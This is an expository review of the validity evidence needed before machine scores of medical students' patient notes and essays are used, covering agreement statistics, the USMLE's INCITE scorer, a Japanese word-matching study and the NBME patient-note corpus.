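# Automated scoring of written clinical reasoning and essays in medical education: the validity evidence needed before machine scores are used

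## Written tasks, machine scorers and the meaning of validity

Automated scoring uses software to mark written or spoken answers. It dates from 1967, and large admission and language tests such as the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language have long used it on essays. Most work has focused on judging people's command of a language. Clinical writing is a newer subject, and only one of the scoring chapters in Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023) deals with it.

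Medical students write notes about patients they have examined, essays defending a diagnosis, and short answers to open questions. Physicians or trained raters mark these by hand against a rubric, the written criteria for each score. Because this is slow and expensive, medical schools and examination bodies have turned to software for some of the marking. A mark that can keep a student from a licence needs much more evidence behind it than one used only as feedback on a practice note, and most of the argument about machine scoring is about what that additional evidence must be.

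### What students write

All these tasks are meant to measure clinical reasoning, which is their construct, the testing term for the ability examiners want to measure. Runyon, Harik and Barone (2022), in *“Cephalgia” or “migraine”?*, divide it into gathering information, drawing up a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the complaint, most likely first), choosing a leading diagnosis, justifying it, and choosing the next tests. Multiple-choice questions can measure some of these skills but have trouble with the rest because the right answer is already on the page, and a student who would never have thought of a diagnosis may still recognise it. Test specialists call this cueing.

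The patient note is the structured record a student writes after seeing a simulated patient. Until it was discontinued, the clinical skills test in the US licensing examination had each examinee see twelve standardized patients, people trained to portray a case the same way for every examinee. Examinees had fifteen minutes with each patient and ten to write the note. The note had four parts: the history, the physical examination, up to three diagnoses ranked by plausibility with the findings that supported each, and the tests to order. Physicians gave it one score for data gathering and another for data interpretation. Medical schools use similar notes in the OSCE (objective structured clinical examination), a circuit of timed stations.

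Compared with a multiple-choice item, a student's note mainly adds evidence of what the student thought to look for, because no list of options prompts the student to ask about, for example, a cough at night. But if the note doesn't mention the cough, the reader can't tell whether the student never asked about it or asked and thought it unimportant.

A summary statement is much shorter and condenses the case into a sentence or two. Good ones translate the patient's story into abstract medical terms (acute or chronic, one joint or several), which teachers call semantic qualifiers. An example is "A 60-year-old man with acute, painful swelling of one knee." The student has to decide what matters and drop everything else. Daniel, Rencic, Durning and colleagues (2019) observe in *Clinical reasoning assessment methods* that students tend to include needless detail and lack a concise synthesis.

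In a diagnostic justification essay, the student explains which findings support the leading diagnosis and which count against the alternatives. A multiple-choice test gives the same mark to a student who chose "pulmonary embolism" after weighing the leg swelling against the clear chest film and to one who eliminated four options that looked wrong. The essay can show this difference, at least if the student's written account resembles the thinking that led to the answer.

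Daniel and colleagues define short answers as those of fewer than three sentences. Some questions ask for a single diagnosis or test, others for a relation between several concepts. They avoid cueing and take little time, so an examiner can fit more cases into an hour than with essays. They are difficult to mark because the same answer can be correctly worded in many ways. The title of Runyon and colleagues' article refers to this problem, using the example that cephalgia is a headache and a migraine is one particular kind.

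Written tasks have not been shown to measure clinical reasoning better overall than multiple-choice tests. High-stakes multiple-choice tests typically reach a reliability above 0.85 in six to eight hours, where 1 would mean that a repeat of the test ranked everyone identically. Short-answer tests can reach about 0.8 with 20 questions, 5.5 hours and two physicians reading every answer. Drawing on a 1990 study by Day, Norcini and colleagues, Daniel and colleagues report that short essay tests did not appear to add validity beyond multiple choice, and they call the usefulness of such tests questionable given the marking effort. Machine marking would solve the problem of effort but not the missing gain in validity. The argument that written tasks add validity still rests on what students have to do in them.

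Human raters are also an unreliable standard for these tasks. Agreement between raters of written notes is generally only fair to moderate. They differ over whether a note should be complete or concise, which findings are relevant, and how strict to be, and grammatical mistakes can sway them. However, when raters without medical degrees score short answers using a specific rubric, their scores correlate at 0.87 with physicians' scores. Much of the marking therefore doesn't seem to need a physician's judgment at the time of marking, because that judgment is already in the rubric.

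### Four designs of scorer

In *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Joanna Williamson sorts scoring systems partly by where human judgment enters them. This is also a useful way to compare the four designs that matter for medical writing.

In phrase matching, physicians list the findings and diagnoses an answer should contain, and software searches for each one, first in the exact words, then allowing for misspellings, then through a dictionary of equivalents. "Wakes up at night coughing" would count as nocturnal cough. INCITE, the system the National Board of Medical Examiners developed for the licensing examination's patient notes, works this way. An examiner can trace every point to a piece of text, but the software gives no credit for an insight that is not on the list.

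Another design predicts human scores from features of the text. Software turns each answer into numbers, such as its length, the range of its vocabulary or its count of certain word sequences, and a statistical model finds the weights that best reproduce the marks human raters gave to a training set. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* stresses that, unlike a person marking by rubric, the software typically doesn't compare the answer with the criteria at all. In 2013, David Williamson described an inherent risk of this fitting in essay scoring. An important feature that software measures badly will get a small weight, while a minor feature that it measures precisely may get a large one. Length is the feature usually suspected of getting too much weight. Yaneva and von Davier note that spelling and syntax are also irrelevant to clinical reasoning.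 Any score differences they cause are construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences that come from something other than the ability being tested. In newer versions, a neural network chooses the features, and even experts can't see how it combines them.

Similarity scoring compares a new answer with answers that people have already marked and gives it the mark of its closest match. The comparison may use simple string matching or a language model tuned on marked answers. Similarity scoring has done very well where marks depend on the presence of specific concepts, so it suits short answers best. An unusual but correct answer has no close match, so the system should pass it to a human marker.

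In the newest design, a language model, trained on huge amounts of text, receives the rubric and the answer in a prompt and returns a score. It needs no marked training set, though the prompt may include a few examples. The main attraction is that one system could serve every case and every examination. But the same answer may get a different mark on a second run, which never happened with phrase matching or simple feature models. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) cites research in which small changes to the instructions' wording altered the scores, and other work that found a verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of substance. Joanna Williamson points out that writing "apply this rubric" into a prompt does not make the rubric part of the model. Someone still has to check which features of an answer affect its score.

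### Validity belongs to a use

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition was issued by three American professional associations in 2014, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. So neither a test nor a piece of software is valid in itself. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and its results correlate with prostate cancer, but most authorities no longer recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer and because the biopsies and treatment that follow do harm. The same test remains useful for monitoring men who have already been treated for prostate cancer.

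Machine scores can also be valid for one use and not for another. A scorer that reliably identifies excellent notes may be fit to decide which notes can skip a second reading but unfit to decide who fails, because that decision depends on how accurately it scores weak notes. For the same reason, "validated" is nearly meaningless in a vendor's brochure. According to Cook and Hatala, the word means only that somebody collected evidence. It doesn't specify what the evidence was, whether it was favourable, or which students it came from.

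Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, described four linked inferences that lead from an answer to a decision, and a validity argument as the evidence for each one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015) explained this framework for medical educators. Suppose a student sees a standardized patient with a cough and writes a note that scores 8 out of 10.

The scoring inference is the step from the student's note to its score of 8. It holds if the score reflects the note's strengths and weaknesses. If the student wrote that the patient wakes up coughing and the rater, human or machine, gave no credit for a nocturnal cough, the validity argument fails at this first step.

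Generalization is the inference from this score to the score the student would get across all the cases the examiners might have set. Performance varies a lot from one case to another (case specificity), so the student who wrote a good note on the cough may write a poor one on a headache. A single note, even if well marked, is therefore weak evidence of how the student would do on other cases. Daniel and colleagues cite high reliability for OSCEs with 10 to 14 stations over three to four hours.

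Extrapolation is the inference that examination results reflect performance with real patients. A student who writes a sound note about an actor playing a patient, for example, should also reason soundly about someone admitted with pneumonia. Evidence for this inference is thin, and Daniel and colleagues found no meaningful data on whether OSCE results predict later clinical reasoning. They do cite two large studies in which scores on key-feature examinations, which ask only about the critical decisions in each case, correlated with clinical practice, so such evidence can be obtained.

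The decision inference goes from the score to an action, such as making every student who scores below 6 repeat a clinical placement. It fails if many of those students were already competent, or if repeating the placement doesn't help the others.

A machine scorer enters at the scoring step, but Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) argued in *A framework for evaluation and use of automated scoring* that a test's earlier evidence does not settle the remaining three inferences. Automated scoring creates new ways to cheat, and it may change how people write and how others read the scores. Students who find out that software counts expected findings have an incentive to list as many as they can. Generalization also needs new evidence, because scorers trained on one item often do badly on others without new training and checking. In the words of the Center for Assessment, "every item is its own research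 project," so a scorer that works on the cough case has to be checked again on the headache case.

Kane's four inferences may also be too few. In *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework*, Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024) find limitations in what each inference covers and draw on language testing for a fuller model. Shaw and Crisp's scheme for school examinations includes a step before scoring to check whether the task draws out the intended ability. This is a concern for diagnostic justification essays because a student can guess the diagnosis and then write a good defence of it.

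The 2014 *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence, which go back to a scheme that Samuel Messick published in 1989. The medical examples here are illustrations.

| Source of evidence | What it concerns | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the task and rubric match the construct | A panel of physicians agrees on the findings that a note about suspected pulmonary embolism must contain |
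| Response process | Whether students and raters do what the interpretation assumes | Students think aloud while writing, and the recordings show them reasoning from the findings |
| Internal structure | How the parts of the test relate to each other | Scores on twelve patient notes are consistent enough to rank students dependably |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go with the measures they should go with, and only those | Note scores rise with years of clinical training and hardly at all with typing speed |
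| Consequences | What the test and the decisions do to people | Students who fail and receive extra teaching write safer notes on the wards a year later |

The five sources describe the kinds of evidence that exist but give an examiner little help in choosing among them. Cook and Hatala consider Kane's chain better for this because it directs attention to the weakest assumption. Extensive reliability data cannot replace evidence about content or consequences. For machine scores, response process deserves more attention than it gets. An examiner can ask a human rater why a note lost two points, or look up the reason if the score came from phrase matching. With a neural network, researchers have to probe for the reason, for example by adding irrelevant sentences to a note and checking whether its score goes up.

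Nearly all studies of machine scoring report agreement with human raters, which is evidence mostly for the scoring inference, and limited evidence even for that. David Williamson listed four claims that a developer might make: that machine scores predict human scores, complement them, replicate them with their faults, or improve on them. A developer who has only agreement figures can claim only prediction, since any method that matches the human marks supports that claim, including one that counts words. The quality of the human marks then limits the strength of the whole argument. According to the 2022 scoring guide from ETS, the US testing organisation, even strong evidence for the human marks together with close agreement is not enough to show that the two sets of scores measure the same thing.

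### How to measure agreement

Exact agreement is the share of answers that the human and the machine score the same. It is simple to understand but easy to inflate. Suppose a human and a machine each mark 100 answers as pass or fail.

| | Machine passes | Machine fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Human fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two agree on 83 + 3 answers, or 86%. Software that passed everybody without reading the answers would agree with this human more often, 90% of the time.

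Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their pass rates but assigned passes at random. Both raters pass 90% and fail 10%, so pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the software that passes everybody, kappa is 0. The low kappa reflects the fact that the machine passes seven of the ten answers the human failed.

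Kappa also depends on how common failure is. If agreement stays at 86%, with the same 7 and 7 split, but both raters fail half of the answers, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.72. The machine now passes 7 of the 50 answers that the human failed. Kappas from a group of strong students and a group of weak ones are therefore hard to compare, and a study that reports only kappa leaves out the more useful information, which is the table used to calculate it.

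Most rubrics have more than two levels, so the size of a disagreement matters. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores. AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), an article from an organisation that accredits business schools, gives the example of a five-level scale, on which 3 against 4 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 4. Squaring the gaps makes the smaller disagreement count one ninth as much as the larger. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the paired scores to the average squared gap expected if the scores were paired at random. With only two levels, QWK equals Cohen's kappa, so it is also 0.22 in the pass-fail example.

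The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, so it ignores a constant difference between them. Suppose 100 answers on a scale from 0 to 5 have human scores spread evenly over 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the machine scores every answer one point higher than the human did. The correlation is then 1.00, but QWK is 0.71 and exact agreement is zero.

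The intraclass correlation is the proportion of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Researchers can compute it for more than two raters, so it suits answers marked by a panel. It has several forms. The consistency form ignores a constant difference between raters, as the ordinary correlation does, and gives 1.00 for the generous machine. The absolute agreement form counts that difference as error and gives 0.72, close to QWK. Papers don't always state which form they used, though the choice can change the conclusion.

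To catch a generous or a harsh machine directly, researchers use the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

Some use the pooled standard deviation of both sets as the divisor. In the generous-machine example, the SMD is 1 / 1.12, or about 0.89, which is very large. In the pass-fail example it is 0, because the machine's seven wrong passes and seven wrong fails cancel. Each statistic misses something that another detects, so no single one is enough.

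### The thresholds of 2012

Williamson, Xi and Breyer's framework proposed numerical limits that researchers and testing companies still use. The QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters. The SMD should be within 0.15 of zero for all test-takers and within 0.10 for each subgroup. The subgroup limit is stricter because of a concern with fairness, which has since led to its own statistical methods.

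Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain that the 0.70 threshold corresponds to roughly half of the variance in scores coming from the scoring model and half from error. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, but squaring gives the share of variance for a correlation and only approximates it for QWK. The threshold is a convention that nobody derived from the harm of a wrong decision, and it could have been set at 0.65 or 0.80.

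The guidelines were also written for automated scores that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, typically with the machine as a second marker whose disagreement can send an essay to another person. A machine that marks alone lacks this safeguard, and the 2012 framework requires a much closer fit between what such a machine measures and the construct. A medical school that lets software mark notes on its own and cites a QWK of 0.72 in support is applying a threshold meant for a safer arrangement.

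The limit on the drop from human agreement is needed because a machine can pass the 0.70 threshold and still agree with physicians much less than they agree with each other. If two physicians reach a QWK of 0.90 with each other and the machine reaches 0.75 with them, it passes the threshold but falls too far below human agreement. Where physicians agree poorly, the 0.70 threshold can instead reject a good machine. The machine's correlation with a single human rater can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two human raters. If two physicians' scores correlate at only 0.45, a machine that perfectly predicted the average score of an unlimited number of physicians would correlate with one of them at just 0.67 and fail the threshold. This is plausible for clinical notes, because their raters agree only moderately.

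ETS researchers have worked on a statistic that gets around the problem, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It asks how well the machine predicts the "true" human score of an answer, meaning the average over all the raters who might have marked it:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the machine's scores against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving everyone the average score. Noise in the human ratings does not hold PRMSE down as it does QWK, although computing PRMSE requires a sample of answers with at least two human scores each. The two statistics can differ widely. Casabianca and colleagues found an item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, which would pass on every usual criterion, but a PRMSE of 0.25. They took it as a warning that rules of thumb for one statistic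 don't carry over to another. The 2022 ETS guide has separate advice for PRMSE values above 0.95, below 0.70 and in between, and has examiners consider how much damage construct-irrelevant variance could do in their test.

For a medical examination, the largest omission is the pass mark. All four limits describe average behaviour over the whole range of scores, but whether a student passes depends on a single cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of students fail. A machine that scores 0.15 standard deviations too high, just inside the limit, would lower the failure rate to about 7.6%, so roughly one in four students who would otherwise fail would pass. Whether that is tolerable depends on what passing permits the student to do.

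The limits do not address repeatability either. In 2012 a scoring engine gave the same answer the same mark every time, so examiners could think of the switch to software as replacing the random error of human raters with consistent, systematic error. Joanna Williamson notes that examiners can no longer assume this with prompted language models, because some of them show both kinds of error. A QWK from a single run does not show how much a model's marks vary between runs.

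The numbers were only one part of the 2012 framework. It also required evidence that the scorer fits the construct, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures, that results hold up across tasks and test forms, and that decisions based on the scores are accurate. The numbers probably became the popular part because they take an afternoon to meet, whereas the other requirements take years.

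Recent guidance retains the 2012 framework more clearly than its numerical thresholds. The 2025 guidelines on technology-based assessment from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers include seven on the automated scoring of written answers. These call for sound statistical methods, clear evaluation criteria, training on answers that people have scored to the highest standard the programme supports, and review of the scorer's performance during and after each test. None of the seven sets a cut-off. Joanna Williamson's paper for Ofqual reproduces the 2012 framework and treats it as still relevant to current AI. Its executive summary also sets no minimum QWK. It concludes that agreement with human marks is not enough by itself, and that the evidence has to come from the particular qualification, using its own candidates and question types.

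QWK is still the agreement measure researchers use most. *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* (Li, Kurimchak and colleagues, 2026) found it in 41.8% of the studies reviewed. Some newer studies compare machine scores with the range of human scores instead of a fixed number. In the study that AACSB published, 10 or 11 faculty members scored each set of answers independently, and the ideal was for the machine to stay within the range of variation among them. This is a stricter version of the older limit on how far machine-human agreement may fall below agreement between humans, and it suits clinical notes, on which competent physicians differ. Researchers have applied the subgroup limit least. Of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 55% acknowledged fairness as an issue, but 11.2% tested for it.

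## Patient notes in the US licensing examination

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) used machine scores long before anyone proposed them for its patient notes. Step 3, the last stage of the examination, includes computer-based case simulations in which examinees order tests and treatments for a virtual patient, whose condition changes with the illness and the examinee's actions. The simulations had been part of the examination for nearly two decades when Margolis and Clauser (2020) described the scoring system.

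Early versions of the scoring used a fixed key. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* describes the field tests of 1989 and 1990, in which examinees typed their orders and the software matched them against 3,000 recognised actions. A committee had listed which actions were essential and which to avoid, and partial credit depended on timing, order and appropriateness.

A committee that writes such a key has to decide in advance how much each action is worth. *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts* instead derived the weights from expert ratings on seven simulated cases. Experts rated a sample of performances, and a regression estimated the weights that best reproduced their ratings, so that the software could score everyone else. The resulting scores corresponded substantially better with the experts' ratings. Later, *Comparison of Automated Scoring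 Methods for a Computerized Performance Assessment* compared five strategies for Step 3, some with a separate algorithm for each case and some with a generic one. Each strategy traded off efficiency, validity and reliability differently. Separate algorithms can give a chest X-ray great weight in one case and none in another, but experts have to rate performances on every new case. A generic algorithm avoids that work but can't adjust the weights to each case.

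Simulations are much easier for a machine to score than patient notes because the software records every order exactly. To score a note, the machine must first interpret what the examinee wrote.

### The note and its two scores

Step 2 Clinical Skills, which used standardized patients, ran from 2004 to 2020 at five sites. Examinees wrote about 330,000 notes a year across its twelve encounters. According to *Automated Scoring of Clinical Patient Notes* (Yaneva, Suen and colleagues, 2024), marking them required more than 100 licensed physicians every year.

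Examinees received only a pass or a fail. They had to pass spoken English, communication and the Integrated Clinical Encounter separately, and the result for the last of these was based mainly on the notes. Each note received two scores. The data gathering score depended on how fully the note recorded the pertinent findings, and the data interpretation score depended on the diagnoses, their order and the evidence offered for each.

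The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the USMLE, had studied language processing for this purpose since 2003. In *Leveraging Natural Language Processing*, Salt, Harik and Barone (2019) argued for combining computer scores with physicians' judgments. The NBME's research led to INCITE (Intelligent Clinical Text Evaluator).

### How INCITE finds a concept

For each case, a committee of physicians lists 10 to 20 findings that a competent note should contain, which the developers call key essentials. According to a chapter by Polina Harik and colleagues in Yaneva and von Davier's book, the software searches a note for each finding, starting with the method that needs the least computation and stopping at the first match.

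INCITE converts the note to lower case, removes stray characters and searches for the key essential word for word. It then checks the note against several dictionaries of variants. A global dictionary holds equivalents that apply to any case. Another comes from two annotators per case, who each mark phrases in about 20 old notes and link them to findings, so that "NKDA" (no known drug allergies) counts as "no drug allergies". They also decide which phrases don't count, such as "abdominal pain for some time", which is too vague for pain in the left lower quadrant lasting two weeks. Staff then recombine the marked phrases to create more variants. If annotators have marked "acetaminophen helps reduce pain" and "pain is controlled with Tylenol", the dictionary gains "Tylenol helps reduce pain".

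No dictionary covers every wording or typing error, so the next step is fuzzy matching. INCITE slides a window along the note and compares the text inside it with the key essential. For a four-word finding it uses windows of three, four, five and six words. The measure of similarity is the Levenshtein ratio:

ratio = (total length of both strings − number of edits) / total length of both strings

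An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one character. Replacing the t in "contusion" with a c and inserting an s gives "concussion", so the two words are two edits apart. They have 19 letters in total, which makes the ratio (19 − 2)/19, or about 0.89, although a contusion is a bruise and a concussion is a brain injury. The harmless typing error "cougf" for "cough" has a ratio of 9/10, or 0.90. A threshold for single words must therefore fall within a very narrow range to accept this typing error and reject the different diagnosis.

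Long phrases need the opposite treatment. "Traveled to Kenya a few weeks back" should count as "traveled abroad two weeks ago", and Harik and colleagues found that only a threshold of around 0.6 would catch it. INCITE therefore lowers the threshold as the window grows:

threshold = starting value − (k × window length) / 100

The value of k sets how fast the threshold falls as the window gets longer. With a starting value of 0.95 and k = 5 (invented numbers), a single word must reach a ratio of 0.90, which narrowly excludes "concussion", and a seven-word window must reach 0.60.

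Fuzzy matching still fails when the words come in a different order. An examinee may write "Antibiotics taken in recent times for his symptoms – negative" where the key has "Negative for recent antibiotics." For these cases INCITE treats a wider stretch of text as a bag of words, checking which words overlap and ignoring their order. This is the riskiest step in principle, because "fever but no cough" and "cough but no fever" contain the same words but report opposite findings.

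Yaneva and colleagues report that the whole procedure can process more than 50,000 notes a day on a desktop computer. Runyon and colleagues describe the developers' routine for repairing the dictionaries. Staff examined notes with high physician scores in which INCITE had missed a finding, and notes with low scores in which it had found one. They repeated this until the software detected findings at roughly the same rate as the annotators. Equal rates are a weak check by themselves, because the rate stays the same if the software misses a finding in one note and wrongly credits it in another.

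### From concepts to a score

For data gathering, the search marks each key essential as one if found and zero if not. A linear regression fitted to physicians' past scores gives each one a weight, and the note's score is a constant plus the weights of those found. If a nocturnal cough has a weight of 0.6, two notes that differ only in that finding get scores 0.6 apart. The developers chose this model over more accurate but opaque ones so that they could explain any difference between two examinees' scores.

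To score data interpretation, INCITE identifies each diagnosis in the note and classifies it as expected, plausible or implausible. The order and categories form a pattern, such as an implausible diagnosis followed by the leading expected one. The software gives a new note the average score that physicians gave to past notes with the same pattern. The penalty for an implausible first choice comes from those physician scores, so it doesn't have to be programmed.

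Yaneva and colleagues report that INCITE can't output the phrase responsible for a match when the match comes from one of its more advanced steps, such as the bag of words. An examinee who appealed could therefore learn which findings had earned credit, but not always where in the note they appeared.

A more serious problem is the loss of information about reasoning. Physicians considered the evidence for each diagnosis when they scored data interpretation, but the pattern includes only the diagnoses' order and category. Suppose two examinees both list migraine and then tension headache. One cites throbbing pain on one side of the head and nausea in the evening, and the other cites nothing relevant. Both get the same machine score, which is the average of the physicians' scores for notes with that pattern, whether well or badly justified. This part of the scorer can measure whether examinees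 reached the right diagnoses but provides little information about how they reached them.

Data gathering scores lose less, because the physicians' rubric also centred on the key essentials. Harik and colleagues question whether human ratings should be the standard. They argue that if experts agree that the best justification of a diagnosis names four particular findings and includes nothing inaccurate or irrelevant, examiners can judge software by how accurately it identifies those features. This is a good argument for a task of recording facts, provided that the committee's list is right. But INCITE meets only part of this standard, because it searches for listed findings and does not penalise inaccurate or irrelevant content. An examinee who writes down everything the patient mentioned loses time but no points. Because the regression adds up findings one by one, a smoking history is worth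 the same whether or not the note also records the weight loss that makes it alarming.

### How well it found the concepts

Harik and colleagues tested the search on the data gathering section of notes from 18 cases, chosen to represent the range of the examination. They reported F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the software's detections that are right) and recall (the share of the findings present that it detects). It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and equals 1 only when both do.

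| Methods in use | Mean F1, 18 cases | F1, hardest case for exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match to the key essential | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| With the global dictionary | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| With the annotators' phrases | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| With recombined phrases | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| With fuzzy and bag-of-words matching | 0.92 | 0.89 |

In these figures, a finding counts as present if either annotator marked it. When both had to mark it, the full system reached 0.90. The annotators' phrases produce the largest gain, but they take hours of work per case. Fuzzy and bag-of-words matching help most in the cases where the dictionaries perform worst, so performance varies much less between cases.

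The developers wanted INCITE's errors to be missed findings rather than false ones, because a missed finding would only send a good examinee's notes to a physician. In total over the 18 cases, INCITE appears to have missed more findings than it falsely detected.

| | INCITE found it | INCITE did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators found it | 847 | 107 | 954 |
| Annotators did not | 43 | 438 | 481 |

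INCITE missed 11% of the findings that were present in the notes and gave credit for 9% of those that were absent. Misses outnumber false credits by about two and a half to one mainly because the notes contained twice as many findings as they lacked. If these rates hold for a weak note with only 4 of 16 key essentials, INCITE will on average miss about 0.4 of a finding and give false credit for 1.1. Weak notes are the ones for which false credit is dangerous, so a published error count for them alone would be more useful than the overall ratio.

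The sample is also small, since only five notes per case, 90 in all, were kept out of the system's development. Other tests gave different results. *An interpretable natural language processing system for written medical examination assessment* (Sarker, Klein and colleagues, 2019) reported an F1 of 0.89 for an earlier version, with recall (0.91) above precision (0.87), the reverse of the later design. When Yaneva and colleagues ran INCITE on 178 cases, its F1 was 0.90 on the notes that had supplied its phrases but only 0.76 on held-out notes. Precision on the held-out notes was still 0.95, but recall fell to 0.64, so the software missed more than a third of what examinees had written. The dictionaries evidently matched the wording of the examinees who had supplied the phrases better than that of examinees in general.

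In this larger test, examinees used an average of about 29 characters to express the findings that INCITE got wrong, against 16 for those it got right. An examinee who writes in abbreviations may therefore score higher than one who records the same facts in full phrases. That difference would be construct-irrelevant variance, and staff on a busy ward might even prefer the note written in full phrases.

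### A simpler matcher in Japan

A simpler method than INCITE can reach high agreement on concepts if the question is narrow enough. *Evaluation of a Computer-Based Morphological Analysis Method for Free-Text Responses* (Yokokawa, Shikino and colleagues, 2024) tested plain word matching on an optional trial section of Japan's General Medicine In-Training Examination, which residents take in their first two years after medical school. Residents watched a five-minute video of a man with a pulmonary embolism after a leg fracture, then wrote a handover in four parts of up to 100 words each. Because Japanese is written without spaces, software first split the text into words, then used a prepared list to look for each of 18 expected concepts.

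The analysis covered 39 residents and 702 decisions, each about one concept. Software and human scorers disagreed on 14 of them, and F1 was 0.97. The paper also gives a disagreement rate of 7.2%, but 14 out of 702 is 2%. On review, the researchers judged the machine correct in 10 of the 14 cases. Human scorers had overlooked a fracture and the drug amlodipine, and had accepted "echo" with no organ named. They had also accepted misspellings, which count as errors in this examination because a handover must be exact. INCITE's designers chose not to count misspellings as errors, so the correct score for a misspelling depends on the construct being measured.

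The total scores didn't differ significantly either, but with 39 people that is poor evidence that the two methods are equivalent. The matcher also gives credit for a heart murmur when someone writes "no heart murmur". That fault would disqualify it from scoring an ordinary patient note, where denied symptoms matter as much as reported ones.

### Passing the strong and rereading the rest

The case for using INCITE did not depend on perfect scoring, because the NBME did not plan to fail anyone on the software's scores alone. The software would score all of an examinee's notes and combine the scores into one. Anyone far enough above the pass mark would pass without a physician reading the notes. Physicians would rate the notes of low scorers and any notes the software had trouble processing. The developers expected this to save between 150,000 and 200,000 human ratings a year, about half the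 total.

Letting the software pass examinees requires less evidence than letting it fail them. A low machine score has at least two explanations: the examinee left findings out, or wrote them in words missing from the software's dictionaries. With recall at 0.64, the second is common, and the examiners would have to rule it out for each person the software failed. There are fewer ways to get a high score undeservedly, mainly false credit and deliberate keyword listing, and false credit would have to recur over many notes to lift a failing examinee well above the pass mark. The examiners need to show that almost nobody who deserves to fail can reach the higher threshold, which doesn't require accurate scores near the pass mark, where accuracy is hardest to achieve. If the software underrates a good examinee, a physician has to spend time scoring the notes.

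The remaining error affects patients, who may be treated by a doctor who should not have passed. Runyon and colleagues report that, in their simulations, the system could pass nearly 75% of examinees "with zero classification error." They give no sample size, margin of error or details of the simulation, so readers can judge only whether the claim is plausible.

Suppose that physicians would fail 10% of 30,000 examinees, that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and that the overall machine and physician scores correlate at 0.90, which is very high. If the top 75% by machine score passed, about 130 of them would be people whom the physicians would have failed. At a correlation of 0.95, there would still be about 25. The number could be zero only if the correlation is higher still, fewer people fail, or errors are rarer among low scorers than a bell curve implies. Averaging over twelve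 notes removes much of the noise in single notes, so the claim of zero isn't absurd.

The size of the simulation also matters. If the machine passed 1,000 examinees in the simulation without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% limit when a sample contains no errors), or nearly 70 wrong passes a year among the 22,500 people it would pass. And the simulation can't have included examinees who had adapted their writing to the software. The evidence supports a claim of no errors in the simulation, and the developers' more cautious plan, to save half of the marking rather than three quarters, suited that evidence better.

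In September 2019, ECFMG, the body that certifies graduates of foreign medical schools, publicly announced a different arrangement. Its notice, *Computer-Assisted Scoring Coming to Step 2 CS*, said that physicians would also score any note below the 50th percentile of machine scores, and that the examinee would get the average of the two scores. The machine's score would still count after a physician had read the note. Suppose the pass mark is 5.5, a physician gives 6, and INCITE gives 4 because it missed findings in long sentences. The average is 5, below the pass mark. Because averaging can turn a physician's pass into a fail, it needs the stronger evidence that the pass-only design does not need. Harik and colleagues, and Runyon and colleagues, later described physicians as rescoring or reviewing the notes and did not mention averaging.

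The notice gave October 2019 as the starting date, but according to Harik and colleagues, the launch was due within days of the examination's end and INCITE never went into use. Yaneva and colleagues call it "operationally used", but Harik and colleagues address the question directly and are more likely to be right. The USMLE suspended Step 2 Clinical Skills in May 2020 because of the pandemic, and USMLE (2021) announced on 26 January 2021 that it would not return, though the Step 3 simulations would continue. In USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021), an official said that the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the examination's value all contributed, but that none was decisive alone. So there is no record of examinees writing for INCITE, or of what happened to those it passed.

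### The corpus and the contest

After the examination ended, the NBME released the history sections of 43,985 patient notes, from 10 cases and 35,156 examinees. Medical practitioners annotated 2,840 of them. Until then, concerns about examination security had kept such data inside institutions, and researchers had worked on small private sets. In 2022 the NBME used the corpus for a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entrants had to find the exact words in the notes that expressed each concept. The NBME gives the example of "clothes fit looser" for diminished appetite, two phrases that a program could not match by comparing their spelling.

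The contest drew 1,471 teams. The top three finished within 0.001 of each other, with an F1 of about 0.89 for marking the right characters. Pairs of annotators had reached only 0.84 on the same measure, so inconsistent annotation probably limited the leaders more than their methods did. Most of the best entries used DeBERTa, a neural language model, and first trained it to predict hidden words in unannotated notes. This adapted the model to examinees' writing before it was trained on the annotations.

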